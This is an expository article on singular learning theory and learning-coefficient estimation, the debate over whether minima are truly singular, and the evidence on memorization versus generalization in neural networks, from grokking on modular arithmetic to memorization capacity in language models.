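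The pair thus falls into three different classes of rival descriptions, depending on the experiment. The two minima are indistinguishable in principle from outputs alone, distinguishable from a learner's error only with more resources than are feasible today, and easy to tell apart by taking derivatives. It would be false to claim, based only on the number of samples required, that nobody could tell a singular minimum from a flat one.

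The derivative is so much more informative than the loss because the loss contains c squared multiplied by the square of w, which is already small. Bushnaq and colleagues show that, for squared error at a perfect fit, the Hessian is an average over inputs of products of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the weights. A non-zero derivative in some direction at a single input therefore proves that the direction has positive curvature, if that input and its neighbours have a positive probability of occurring. The curvature is exactly zero only if the derivative is zero on every input that can occur, and showing this usually takes a proof.

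### What stays hidden in a real network

The example is unusually clear because its input distribution is known exactly. A real network's learning coefficient is a property of the population loss, which researchers can only estimate from samples. The empirical loss can have zero curvature in some directions because there are too few examples. At a perfect fit with squared error, each training example adds curvature in at most one direction per output. So a network with a million weights and one output, fitted perfectly to 10,000 examples, has at least 990,000 directions of zero curvature in its empirical loss. More examples could reveal curvature in many of them.

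Training also stops short of the minimum. If it stops at w = 0.001 in the example, the curvature there, 2c² + 12w², is 0.00001202 for c = 10⁻⁴ and 0.000012 for c = 0. These values differ by less than 0.2 percent, and a researcher who measured curvature at that point would find it positive even if the minimum were singular. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) warns that stopping short of the minimum can even make the usual sampling estimates of the coefficient negative, although the true coefficient never is.

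Bushnaq and colleagues propose a remedy called the behavioural loss, which measures how far an altered network's outputs are from the original network's on the training data. The original weights are a minimum of this loss by construction, so it no longer matters where training stopped. But the researcher still has to choose the scale ε. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing it on the question at hand, for instance on how much networks trained with different seeds vary, and call the general choice an open problem.

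Rounding also restricts what can be measured. A language model's loss stays above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly, and subtracting two such losses in 64-bit arithmetic can't reliably reveal a difference of 10⁻¹⁶. Strictly, a computer can store only finitely many weight settings, so the limit of ever smaller ε doesn't exist. The online essay *My impression of singular learning theory* starts from this fact and replaces volume with a count of the settings that produce each function. Its author accepts that the continuous theory correctly describes the limit of infinite data, but doubts that the limit adds predictions about real networks. One commenter replied that such a count would depend intricately on how the computer represents numbers, making it harder to reason about than a volume. The one-weight example supports the author's doubt about the limit, but doesn't count against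 the finite-scale volumes reported in the table.

### Degeneracies known by proof

Some degeneracies, meaning ways to change the weights without changing the function, follow from the architecture alone. They hold for every input, so establishing them requires no experiment. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these degeneracies.

The simplest symmetry is swapping two units along with their weights. A layer of 1,000 similar units has 1,000! equivalent orderings. But *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that these permutations are discrete and only relabel parts. They therefore create separate copies of a minimum, not flat directions. The copies multiply the total volume by a constant and leave the exponent λ unchanged.

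Rescaling a ReLU unit creates a free direction. For any positive number g, ReLU(g·z) = g·ReLU(z), so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by g and dividing its outgoing weights by g leaves the function unchanged. Suppose the incoming weight is a, the outgoing weight is b, and the loss is (ab − 1)². Then a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function, and the curvature along the curve ab = 1 is zero at both points. Across the curve, however, the curvature is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) concludes that researchers have to remove such symmetries before they can interpret flatness. The learning coefficient, by contrast, is 1/2 at both points, and Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables can alter it.

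Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text, have a larger symmetry. Each head multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. Only the product of the two matters, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the result unchanged. For a head with 128 internal dimensions, this gives 128² = 16,384 free directions if both matrices have full rank, and makes the coefficient at least 8,192 lower than a count of the weights would suggest. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) adds that such symmetries are exact only in arithmetic without rounding, and that heads that share matrices have to change together.

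The same work excludes another apparent symmetry. Many networks contain normalization layers, which divide their inputs by a measure of how much those inputs vary. Doubling the weights before such a layer would make no difference, except that programmers add a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If the variance is 1, doubling the weights changes the layer's output by about four parts in a million. The direction is therefore flat but not singular. A person can establish this by reading a line of code, though the change could vanish in 16-bit rounding.

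### Degeneracies that depend on the data

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) distinguishes functional symmetries, which preserve the output for every input, from loss symmetries, which preserve only the loss. Every functional symmetry is also a loss symmetry, but some loss symmetries are not functional, and these can disappear when the data change.

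*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives an example with both a degeneracy known by proof and one that depends on the data. A network with two weights computes b·aʳ·xʳ, where r is a whole number of at least 2. When r = 2, doubling a and dividing b by 4 leaves the function unchanged, and this symmetry lowers the learning coefficient λ from 1 to 1/2 whatever the target is. If the target is exactly zero, λ falls further, to 1/4, but it is still 1/2 if the target is 10⁻³⁰·x². Graziani also proves that some singular points in the set of functions a polynomial network can represent, such as certain places where two sheets of that set cross, don't lower λ at all, so even someone who knew λ exactly could miss them.

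Murfet calls the symmetries that come from the network's form "boring" and finds the theory interesting for the degeneracies that differ between solutions. Many of these depend on the data. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the case where a layer's activations are linearly dependent. In the simplest version, two units have the same activation on every input that occurs. Increasing the next layer's weight on one unit by t and decreasing its weight on the other by t then leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

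Now suppose the two activations differ by 1 on one input in a billion. The same shift raises the average squared error in the sum by 10⁻⁹ × t², so the direction is flat but not singular. The curvature is exactly zero only if the data distribution excludes that rare input, and nobody has specified a distribution such as "text that people write" precisely enough to determine whether it does.

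## What estimates of the learning coefficient measure

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient of a large trained network exactly, so researchers estimate it. They make many small changes to the trained weights and record how much the loss rises. They can do this without knowing whether the minimum is singular or merely flat, and they disagree about which of these properties the estimate measures.

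### How the estimator works

The usual method is the local learning coefficient estimator, which Lau and colleagues introduced. It starts at the trained weights w* and takes a random walk through nearby weights. At each step the sampler moves the weights a little way down the slope of the loss on a small batch of examples, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise. In the long run, the walk should visit each setting w with a probability proportional to

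exp(−t Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where Lₙ is the empirical loss on n training examples and γ is the strength of the pull. The number t is n multiplied by a factor β called the inverse temperature. A high t means a low temperature, at which the walk stays where the loss is low.

The researcher discards the early part of the walk, averages the loss over the rest, subtracts the loss at w*, and multiplies by t:

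λ̂ = t × (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*))

A network with one weight shows why this works. If the loss is w² and the pull is weak, w follows a bell curve with variance 1/(2t), so the average excess loss is 1/(2t) and the estimate is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average excess loss is 1/(4t) and the estimate is 1/4. Both estimates are correct. For the earlier example, c²w² + w⁴, the estimate depends on t, just as λ(ε) depended on ε.

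Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, so t is about 72,000 for a million examples. Watanabe proved, under technical conditions, that the estimate is asymptotically unbiased for this choice of β, meaning that its average approaches λ as n goes to infinity. The theorem doesn't bound the error at any particular n. It also assumes a hard boundary around w*, and Lau and colleagues conjecture that a suitable pull γ gives the same coefficient.

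Researchers often use much higher temperatures because the sampler behaves better there. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give t = 10 as the setting for recent work on the language model Pythia-6.9B. At that setting, an estimate of 5 would mean that the average loss of the sampled weights is 0.5 higher than the loss of the trained weights, which is far from the limit where the excess loss approaches zero.

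### Tests against known coefficients

Deep linear networks multiply the input by several matrices, with no other operation in between. They have no practical use, but mathematicians have derived their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million weights. The exact coefficient of ResNet18, an image classifier, is unknown, so they could only compare estimates with each other. Training with higher learning rates or smaller batches gave lower estimates and better accuracy on test images.

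Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that Lau and colleagues compared each estimate with the smallest coefficient of any solution, although a particular solution may have a larger one. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed solutions with known coefficients and tested five sampling algorithms on them. Every algorithm had an average error close to zero at some step size, but many of the basic sampler's runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was that small. The basic sampler also underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions. Two adaptive samplers were more reliable overall, though they overestimated the coefficient at typical solutions.

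This success lacks a theoretical explanation. Proofs that such samplers converge generally assume a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate the usual limits. Their experiments also use a soft pull, so they don't meet the conditions of Watanabe's theorem.

A more basic limitation is that the benchmark uses deep linear networks with several layers, which have exactly singular solutions. The tests therefore show that a sampler can recover the coefficient of a singularity known to exist, but not that an estimate from a language model comes from a singularity.

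### Readings at a finite scale

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) separates three easily confused quantities: the result of one finite walk, the result of an infinitely long walk at the same temperature and pull, and the learning coefficient.

The second and third can differ even when the singularity is exact. The loss u²v² has a coefficient of 1/2, but Cai calculates that an ideal sampler at t = 10,000 would return about 0.43. If the walk is centred on the point where the two zero-loss lines cross, the ideal estimate at large t is approximately

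1/2 − 1/(log(16 t h⁴) − 0.58)

where h = 1/√γ is the radius within which the pull keeps the walk. With h = 2, coming within 0.01 of the limit would require t to be about 2 × 10⁴¹. The estimate also depends on h, which the researcher chooses.

Away from a minimum, the estimate can reflect slope alone. In Cai's example, the loss is a straight line with slope g, and the estimator returns −t²h²g², although a learning coefficient is always positive. In five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the average estimate was −3,161 after one pass through the data and 373 after a hundred passes.

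A second estimator uses the variance of the loss along the walk instead of its average, so it doesn't need to subtract a baseline. But measuring the loss on small batches adds noise, which accounted for 77.5 percent of the variance after 40 passes. Between passes 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks, while the estimate corrected for this noise rose. At four times the radius, both rose on average. Cai therefore treats the results as measurements at a stated radius, and identifies them with a learning coefficient only at a minimum, at low temperature, and if the walk stays in the intended region.

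### Vaintrob's objection

In the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the estimates but disputes the usual explanation of them. Vaintrob agrees that singular learning theory (SLT) is exactly right for any fixed network once n is large enough, that the volume of low-loss weights governs how a Bayesian learner generalizes, and that the estimator measures this volume at a chosen scale. But Vaintrob objects that, at realistic values of n, the volume may have little to do with any singularity.

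Part of Vaintrob's argument is that almost any small change to the loss function removes a singularity, unless the singularity comes from symmetries built into the network's architecture. In the one-weight example, changing c from zero to any other number removes the singularity. Real networks usually only approximate the ideal solution, so their losses differ slightly from any singular loss a theorist might write down. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob compares looking for the singularity behind a task to asking for the polynomial degree of an arbitrary continuous function. The function generally has no degree, even though polynomials can approximate it as closely as one likes.

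The other part is that the number of samples needed to guarantee the theory's prediction can grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights. Vaintrob concedes that this is a worst case and that many systems reach their theoretical limits with far fewer samples. Whether networks do so is an empirical question.

One of Vaintrob's examples is writing a large matrix as a product of two others. The exact Bayesian answer depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. In trained networks, most of these values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−α) for α between about 0.3 and 0.5. Applying singular learning theory would mean treating the small values as zero and the large ones as well separated from zero, but a power law declines smoothly, with no gap between small and large values. Vaintrob reports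 that the theory then predicts the wrong growth rate for the free energy, although the essay leaves out most of the mathematics.

Another example is a network that does modular addition. Vaintrob cites an analysis in which each neuron contributes a fixed, generally irrational amount to the free energy, whereas learning coefficients are always rational. Measurements can't detect this difference, because every irrational number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, but they can still be compared with the predicted sizes of the estimate.

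### A network that learns zero

Vaintrob's most detailed example is a network whose minimum is certainly singular. It has one input, 128 hidden units and 256 weights:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x)

Tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the correct output is always zero. Vaintrob writes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which do for normally distributed inputs what sine waves do for periodic signals. The loss is then the sum of the squared coefficients of these polynomials, or modes. Only odd-numbered modes occur, and for typical weights the squared coefficient of mode k shrinks roughly as e^(−π√k).

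A learner with n samples can't detect a mode whose squared amount is much below 1/n. Mode 25 becomes detectable at about 7 million samples, and mode 101 at about 5 × 10¹³. The number of detectable modes grows as the square of log n, and each adds at most about 1/2 to the estimate, which is what a regular weight adds. Vaintrob conjectured that the estimate also grows as the square of log n until it reaches its limit. The results of a sampling experiment were consistent with this, though Vaintrob cautions that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable.

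The essay gave the limit as 64. If all 128 outer weights a are zero, the output is zero for any inner weights b. Each of these 128 constraints contributes 1/2, for a total of 64. Reaching that value would require 128 odd modes and, by the count above, about 6 × 10²¹ samples.

This limit was wrong. A reader objected in the comments, Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same correction, and Vaintrob accepted it. A volume calculation shows the size of the error. Written as a power series, the output has terms in x, x³, x⁵ and so on, and the coefficient of each power is proportional to the sum of the outer weights multiplied by that power of the inner weights. If all the inner weights are small, the high powers almost vanish for any outer weights, and only the first K terms have to cancel. Counting the weights that satisfy both conditions gives, for every whole number K,

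λ ≤ (128 + K² + K)/(4K + 2)

With K = 0 the bound is 64, but with K = 11 it is about 5.7.

Vaintrob replied that the correction leaves the fundamental issue unchanged, and found a lower bound on λ of the same order. The correction doesn't affect the general point that the estimate changes with scale for reasons the limiting coefficient doesn't capture, but it does undermine the astronomical number for this network. An estimate of 5.7 needs just twelve odd modes, so the mode count shows only that the estimate can't reach its limit before about 3.5 million samples. It may take far longer, but the argument doesn't prove this.

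The original conclusion holds again for wider networks. For 10,000 hidden units, the same formula gives a bound of 50. If the true limit is near that value, the count requires about 2 × 10¹⁹ samples. The limit also depends on the activation function. If we replace tanh with a linear function, the loss is the square of a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, there is only one mode, and the limit is 1/2 at any width.

### Patterns too faint to affect the estimate

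Lau, Murfet and colleagues, who defend singular learning theory, write that singular settings usually make up a negligible fraction (measure zero) of all weight settings, but that the geometry around them determines how learning proceeds when data are plentiful. This doesn't answer Vaintrob's concern that few loss functions are singular, because it is about how few points are singular for a given loss. A better answer is Watanabe and Amari's finding that a singularity can affect learning even when the true distribution is only near it.

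Chen and Murfet offer a way to extend this answer to language models. They break down the statistics of text into patterns, or modes, and rank them by strength. One strong pattern in their data is a comma after words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly". Removing all patterns below a chosen strength leaves a simplified distribution of text, called the effective distribution. They then ask how much the estimate would change if the model were sampled using this distribution instead of the real one.

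Let A be a limit on how much the removal changes the slope of the loss, and B a limit on how much it changes the loss itself, anywhere the sampler goes. Chen and Murfet prove that, with a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates very probably differ by less than about

t²QA/(γ − tM) + 2tB

where Q is the steepest slope of the loss in that region and M limits how fast the slope changes. If t = 10, γ = 300, Q = 10, M = 10, and A and B are both 0.001, the difference is at most 0.025. The estimator therefore can't distinguish the real distribution from the simplified one.

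The bound increases with t, so at a lower temperature A and B have to be smaller to give the same guarantee, and fewer patterns can be removed. Temperature thus sets the resolution of the estimate. This could also explain why estimates are stable for language models, even though their training almost certainly stops short of a minimum of the true loss. The weights may be at a minimum of the loss for the patterns the model has learned, though Chen and Murfet suggest this without proving it.

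The theorem may not apply to the models of interest. It requires tM to be less than γ, so with the settings used for Pythia-6.9B, M must be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of M for large transformers (the usual architecture for language models), and the closest figure they cite is a curvature of 150 in a small image network. The proof also requires large batches, but samplers normally use small ones.

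When a reader suggested this work as an answer, Vaintrob praised it but replied that it still deals only with the geometry of the loss, after simplifying the data, and so doesn't address his objection. The theorem partly supports his reply. It shows that faint patterns don't affect the estimate, but not that the loss is singular once they are gone. For a singularity to explain the estimate, the important patterns would have to lie well above some threshold and the rest well below it, and Vaintrob's power-law example has no such threshold.

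The two sides therefore agree that the estimator measures the volume of low-loss weights at some scale, and both can use it in the same way to compare networks. They would disagree about extrapolation. Suppose the estimate is 10 at a million samples. If it stays at 10, the λ log n part of the free energy rises by about 138 between 10⁶ and 10¹² samples. If the estimate grows as the square of log n, the corresponding rise is about 322.

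### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most direct test is to measure the same network at many temperatures and plot the estimate against t. Simple cases predict different curves:

| Loss near the solution | Estimate as t increases |
|---|---|
| w⁴ | Stays at 1/4 |
| u²v² | Rises very slowly towards 1/2 |
| c²w² + w⁴ | Moves from 1/4 to 1/2 when t is around c⁻⁴ |
| Many modes of steadily shrinking size | Rises roughly as the square of log t, until it nears its limit |

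A real network could combine several of these. A curve with long level stretches separated by steps would favour the singular explanation, because it would mean the patterns fall into groups with gaps between them. A smooth rise with no level stretch would favour Vaintrob's explanation. The difference should be visible without extreme values of t, because the square of log t increases 25-fold between t = 10 and t = 100,000. Chen and Murfet note that researchers working on language models have so far varied the temperature mainly to find a setting at which the sampler runs well.

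Such an experiment would need to control for step size, since lower temperatures usually require a different one and a poor choice can bend the curve by itself. It would also need to vary the pull γ, because if the curve's shape changes with γ, it reflects the sampler as much as the network. Even with these controls, a level stretch is evidence only about the temperatures tested. The one-weight loss produces a level stretch even when c isn't zero and the loss has a regular minimum.

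*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) examines individual directions in weight space without random sampling. The method finds a direction in which moving the weights barely changes the network's outputs. It then moves the weights a distance s along that direction and measures the Fisher information, which indicates how sensitive the output probabilities are to a further small move. If the loss grows as s^(2k), the Fisher information grows as s^(2k−2), so the slope of a log-log plot gives k. That direction alone has a learning coefficient of 1/(2k). In a transformer block where theory predicts k = 2, Shirodkar measured 1.95.

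The method also separates directions with a definite k from symmetries, along which the Fisher information stays near zero. In a fine-tuned vision transformer, the unresponsive directions came from symmetries of the architecture. A vision transformer trained from scratch contained a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights had both collapsed, which is a singularity of the kind the theory describes. Shirodkar also found that standard training can leave a deep network's unresponsive directions too diffuse to have a clear k, and a singular model would explain little about such a network.

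Even this method can't confirm that a singularity is exact. In Shirodkar's plots, the Fisher information levels off at very small distances, which Shirodkar attributes to contamination from other directions. In the one-weight example, the Fisher information is proportional to c² + 4w², so it also levels off when w is much smaller than c, but because of real curvature. Either cause could produce a plot that follows the k = 2 line and then levels off.

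## Memorizing and generalizing

Researchers use "memorize" in at least three senses, so whether a network memorized its training examples or learned a rule is harder to define than whether a minimum is singular. The word can mean that the network's weights contain information specific to particular training examples, that the network fails on inputs that were not in its training data, or that it computes by look-up, retrieving a stored answer for each input instead of working it out.

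The three often occur together, as when a student memorizes last year's exam answers, but they don't have to. A filter that marks every email containing the word "prize" as spam will fail on news about the Nobel Prize, although it stores no emails. A multiplication table that covers every input works by look-up and never fails. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that a useful language model has to both recall facts exactly and compose new sentences.

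Even when a model reproduces training text exactly, it may not have stored that text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that later produces the same 31 digits may have stored them or calculated them by multiplication.

### A table and a rule for addition

Adding two numbers modulo 113 means adding them as usual and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. One program could apply this rule, and another could look up each answer in a complete table. Both programs give the same answer for every pair, so their outputs alone cannot distinguish them, even in principle.

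The table and the rule differ internally in size. Specifying one of 113 answers takes log₂ 113, about 6.8 bits, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits, or roughly half that if the program uses the fact that a + b = b + a. The rule fits in a line of code, a few hundred bits at most. A network too small to hold the table must be using a more compact method.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, provide evidence of this kind for division modulo a prime, whose table is almost as large. They trained small transformers on random answers, which no rule can compress, and found that these networks store about 0.785 bits per weight. They then trained networks on half of the real table. For the prime 113, the answers in that half take up about 43,000 bits, enough to fill a network of 55,000 weights. Yet some slightly smaller networks got nearly all the pairs right, including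 those in the half they had never seen. This is strong evidence that the networks don't store a full table, but it isn't proof, because 0.785 bits per weight is only the amount that networks stored after training. In the usual 32-bit format, 55,000 weights could encode about 1.8 million bits.

A network with room for a table may not use one, so the argument doesn't work in reverse. Song and Ye found that some networks with more than enough capacity for the training data generalized straight away. The time needed to memorize fell faster with network size than the time needed to generalize, and the larger networks memorized first.

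### Inside a network during grokking

These larger networks show grokking, in which a network fits its training examples almost perfectly while failing on others, and only much later starts to get the others right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right, but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it got nearly all the other pairs right.

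The network can't have copied those other answers from its training data, so anyone who knows what it trained on can rule out a table of training examples. Training could still conceivably have filled in a complete table somehow. The network has roughly 226,000 weights, enough to store two complete tables at Song and Ye's rate.

Nanda and colleagues settled the matter by finding the rule in the weights. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. Adding the angles adds the numbers, and because an angle starts again after a full turn, the sum comes out modulo 113. To score a possible answer c, the network calculates

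cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is 1 for the correct answer and less for every other. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, which leaves little margin. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and no wrong answer does well on all of them.

To check that the network uses this calculation, the researchers altered its activations. The five frequencies occupy ten directions in the last hidden layer. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Removing everything else halved the original loss.

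They also tracked two losses during training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those frequencies are removed. Removing them should disable the rule but leave the stored answers mostly intact.

The network memorized the training data during the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The rule was therefore gradually replacing the stored answers. Test performance improved sharply only after this, as training removed what was left of the memorized solution.

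Copies of the network saved at pass 1,400 and pass 9,000 would therefore look much the same on an ordinary test, but anyone with the weights could tell them apart. Until someone does, the two count as rivals that just haven't been tested yet. The method is limited because Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies by studying the finished network, and they say they have no general way to predict when a network will start to generalize.

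Researchers can also overlook a rule that a network has learned. Networks learn to multiply modulo a prime, and earlier analyses of them found a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a less intelligible method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mixture appeared because those analyses used the wrong mathematical transform. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Arranging the numbers by exponent makes the pattern simple and shows that the network reduces multiplication to addition.

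Estimates of the learning coefficient also change during grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports 100 training runs of networks with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53. The average estimate rose and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs improved, while accuracy on the training pairs hardly changed. The paper interprets this as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler generalizing one.

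The paper's formulas don't predict that generalizing solutions have the lower coefficient, so that claim rests on the measured curves. With K hidden units and prime p, the formulas give at most pK/2 for the memorizing solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalizing one. For this network, that is at most 27,136 and 80,896, respectively. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the first formula treats one layer as frozen, and a generalizing solution with a special structure could have a lower value. A measure of ordinary curvature peaked and fell along with the estimated coefficient during the transition, so the fall doesn't show that either solution is singular.

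### Networks that do both

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks can easily fit random labels. Since no rule connects these labels to the inputs, the networks must have stored them. So a perfect score on training data is not evidence that a network has learned anything general.

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on half of the pairs for modular addition, after replacing 35 percent of the training answers with random ones. Without any technique to discourage complicated solutions, a network learned to reproduce the false answers and also got nearly all the unseen pairs right. It had memorized in the sense of storing examples, but not in the sense of failing on new inputs.

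In these networks, some neurons applied the addition rule, with weights that rose and fell periodically as the rule requires, and others memorized the false labels. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons starting with the least periodic, the network lost the false answers but still added correctly. When they started with the most periodic, the opposite happened. Under weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, a network gave the true answers even for pairs with false labels, so it scored about 65 percent on its training data and 100 percent on unseen pairs.

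A network can also contain a general rule but do badly on unseen examples. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained a network on data in which 80 percent of the answers were false, and it did badly on unseen pairs. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, the network was almost perfect on those pairs. Testing only the original network on unseen pairs would have suggested that it contained no rule.

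Liu and Lu chose the filter knowing that addition relies on periodic weights, but the filter leaves something for the network to supply. This is the best reply to the objection that they put the rule in themselves. For a neuron to contribute to addition, the phase of its output wave (how far the wave is shifted) must equal the sum of the phases of its two input waves. The filter doesn't impose this relation, yet neurons in a network with 30 percent false answers approximately obeyed it. In networks trained to subtract, the output phase matched the difference instead.

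Deleting whole neurons improved accuracy much less than filtering did. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule and the stored exceptions are spread across the same neurons, whereas Doshi and colleagues found them more neatly divided in networks with a different activation function. Researchers can tell whether a network contains a hidden rule if they have the weights and a good guess about the rule, but nobody has a reliable test that works without such a guess.

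### Equal scores, different rules

Two networks that both generalize can still learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and in the order of the training examples. They scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test sentences, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1 percent of the answers.

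McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences for which common shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, where guessing would give 50. A copy that scores 0 need not have stored any examples. It behaves as if it had learned a false general rule, that sentences with the same words imply each other. Larger models and longer training reduce this reliance on shared words, according to *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022).

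The diagnostic set is easy to run, so these copies had just not yet been given the right test. They can also be separated using their weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, averaged the weights of pairs of the same copies in varying proportions and measured the loss on ordinary sentences. The loss stayed low when both copies did well on the diagnostic set or both did badly, but rose when one did well and the other badly. Groups formed in this way predicted the diagnostic scores far better than the sharpness of each minimum did. The method can reveal that there are two groups, but the diagnostic sentences were needed to identify the difference between them.

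D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Underdetermination instead concerns what anyone can know about the network the procedure returned.

One of their examples is a simple epidemic. Early case counts determine only the growth rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious, much as the data in earlier examples determined only the sum a + b. The growth rate is 0.2 per day when β = 0.4 and D = 5, and also when β = 0.3 and D = 10. But about 15 percent of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 30 percent at the peak of the second.

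D'Amour and colleagues retrained several kinds of model, changing little more than the random seed, and compared the variation on an ordinary test with the variation on a more demanding one:

| Models | Ordinary test | Demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers (ResNet-50) | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 larger image classifiers (BiT) | 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
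| 100 BERT models that rate how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of the model's gender associations with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 BERT models that work out what a pronoun refers to | 96.0 to 96.5% | The same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

Their medical evidence is more mixed. Ten models that detect eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). For ten models that classify skin conditions, only one of the four skin types they analysed showed more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03).

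Any finite test adds chance variation to the measured differences between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of the smaller BERT model on a paraphrase task. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimate for the whole distribution was only 0.21, so most of the apparent difference between runs came from the particular test questions. For the larger BERT model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the difference was real. The range of 0 to 66 percent that McCoy and colleagues found is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test questions.

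### How much a language model can store

A tester can try every input to a network that adds modulo 113, but not every input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens, and a trillion tests would cover one in 10⁸². No network could store a complete table of that many inputs, so one that hasn't learned a rule would realistically have a partial table and some way of handling all other inputs.

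Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on random sequences to measure how large such a table could be. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per weight, obtained with invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model. It reports 2 bits per weight for one model and describes its estimates as lower bounds, because training was short and the measure excludes partly learned sequences. These results and Song and Ye's 0.785 suggest that storage depends heavily on the architecture, the data and the length of training.

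Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at the highest figure, 3.6 bits per weight, it could store only about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it can't be a table of its training text. But 29 billion bits is enough for thousands of books, and researchers have prompted language models to reproduce passages of their training text word for word.

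Morris and colleagues measure how much of a passage a model has stored by comparing the model with a reference model. If the reference needs 200 bits to encode the passage and the tested model needs only 20, they count the 180-bit difference as memorized. They count what the reference can also predict as general knowledge. The result therefore depends on the reference. In their experiments on real text, the reference was a larger model whose training data included the tested model's data. If the reference has also stored the passage, the method will undercount what the tested model memorized.

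### Recall and reasoning in large models

Some answers may come from recall even if the model as a whole is not a lookup table. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as near-exact retrieval of a sequence the model has seen, which typically works only if the wording changes very little. Rewording a question is therefore a natural test for memorization.

Another test hides one option of a published multiple-choice question and asks the model to restore it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models do this far more often than they would by chance. This is good evidence that the models had seen the questions, but it doesn't show that they needed to have seen them to answer correctly, since a model can have memorized a question and also be able to solve it.

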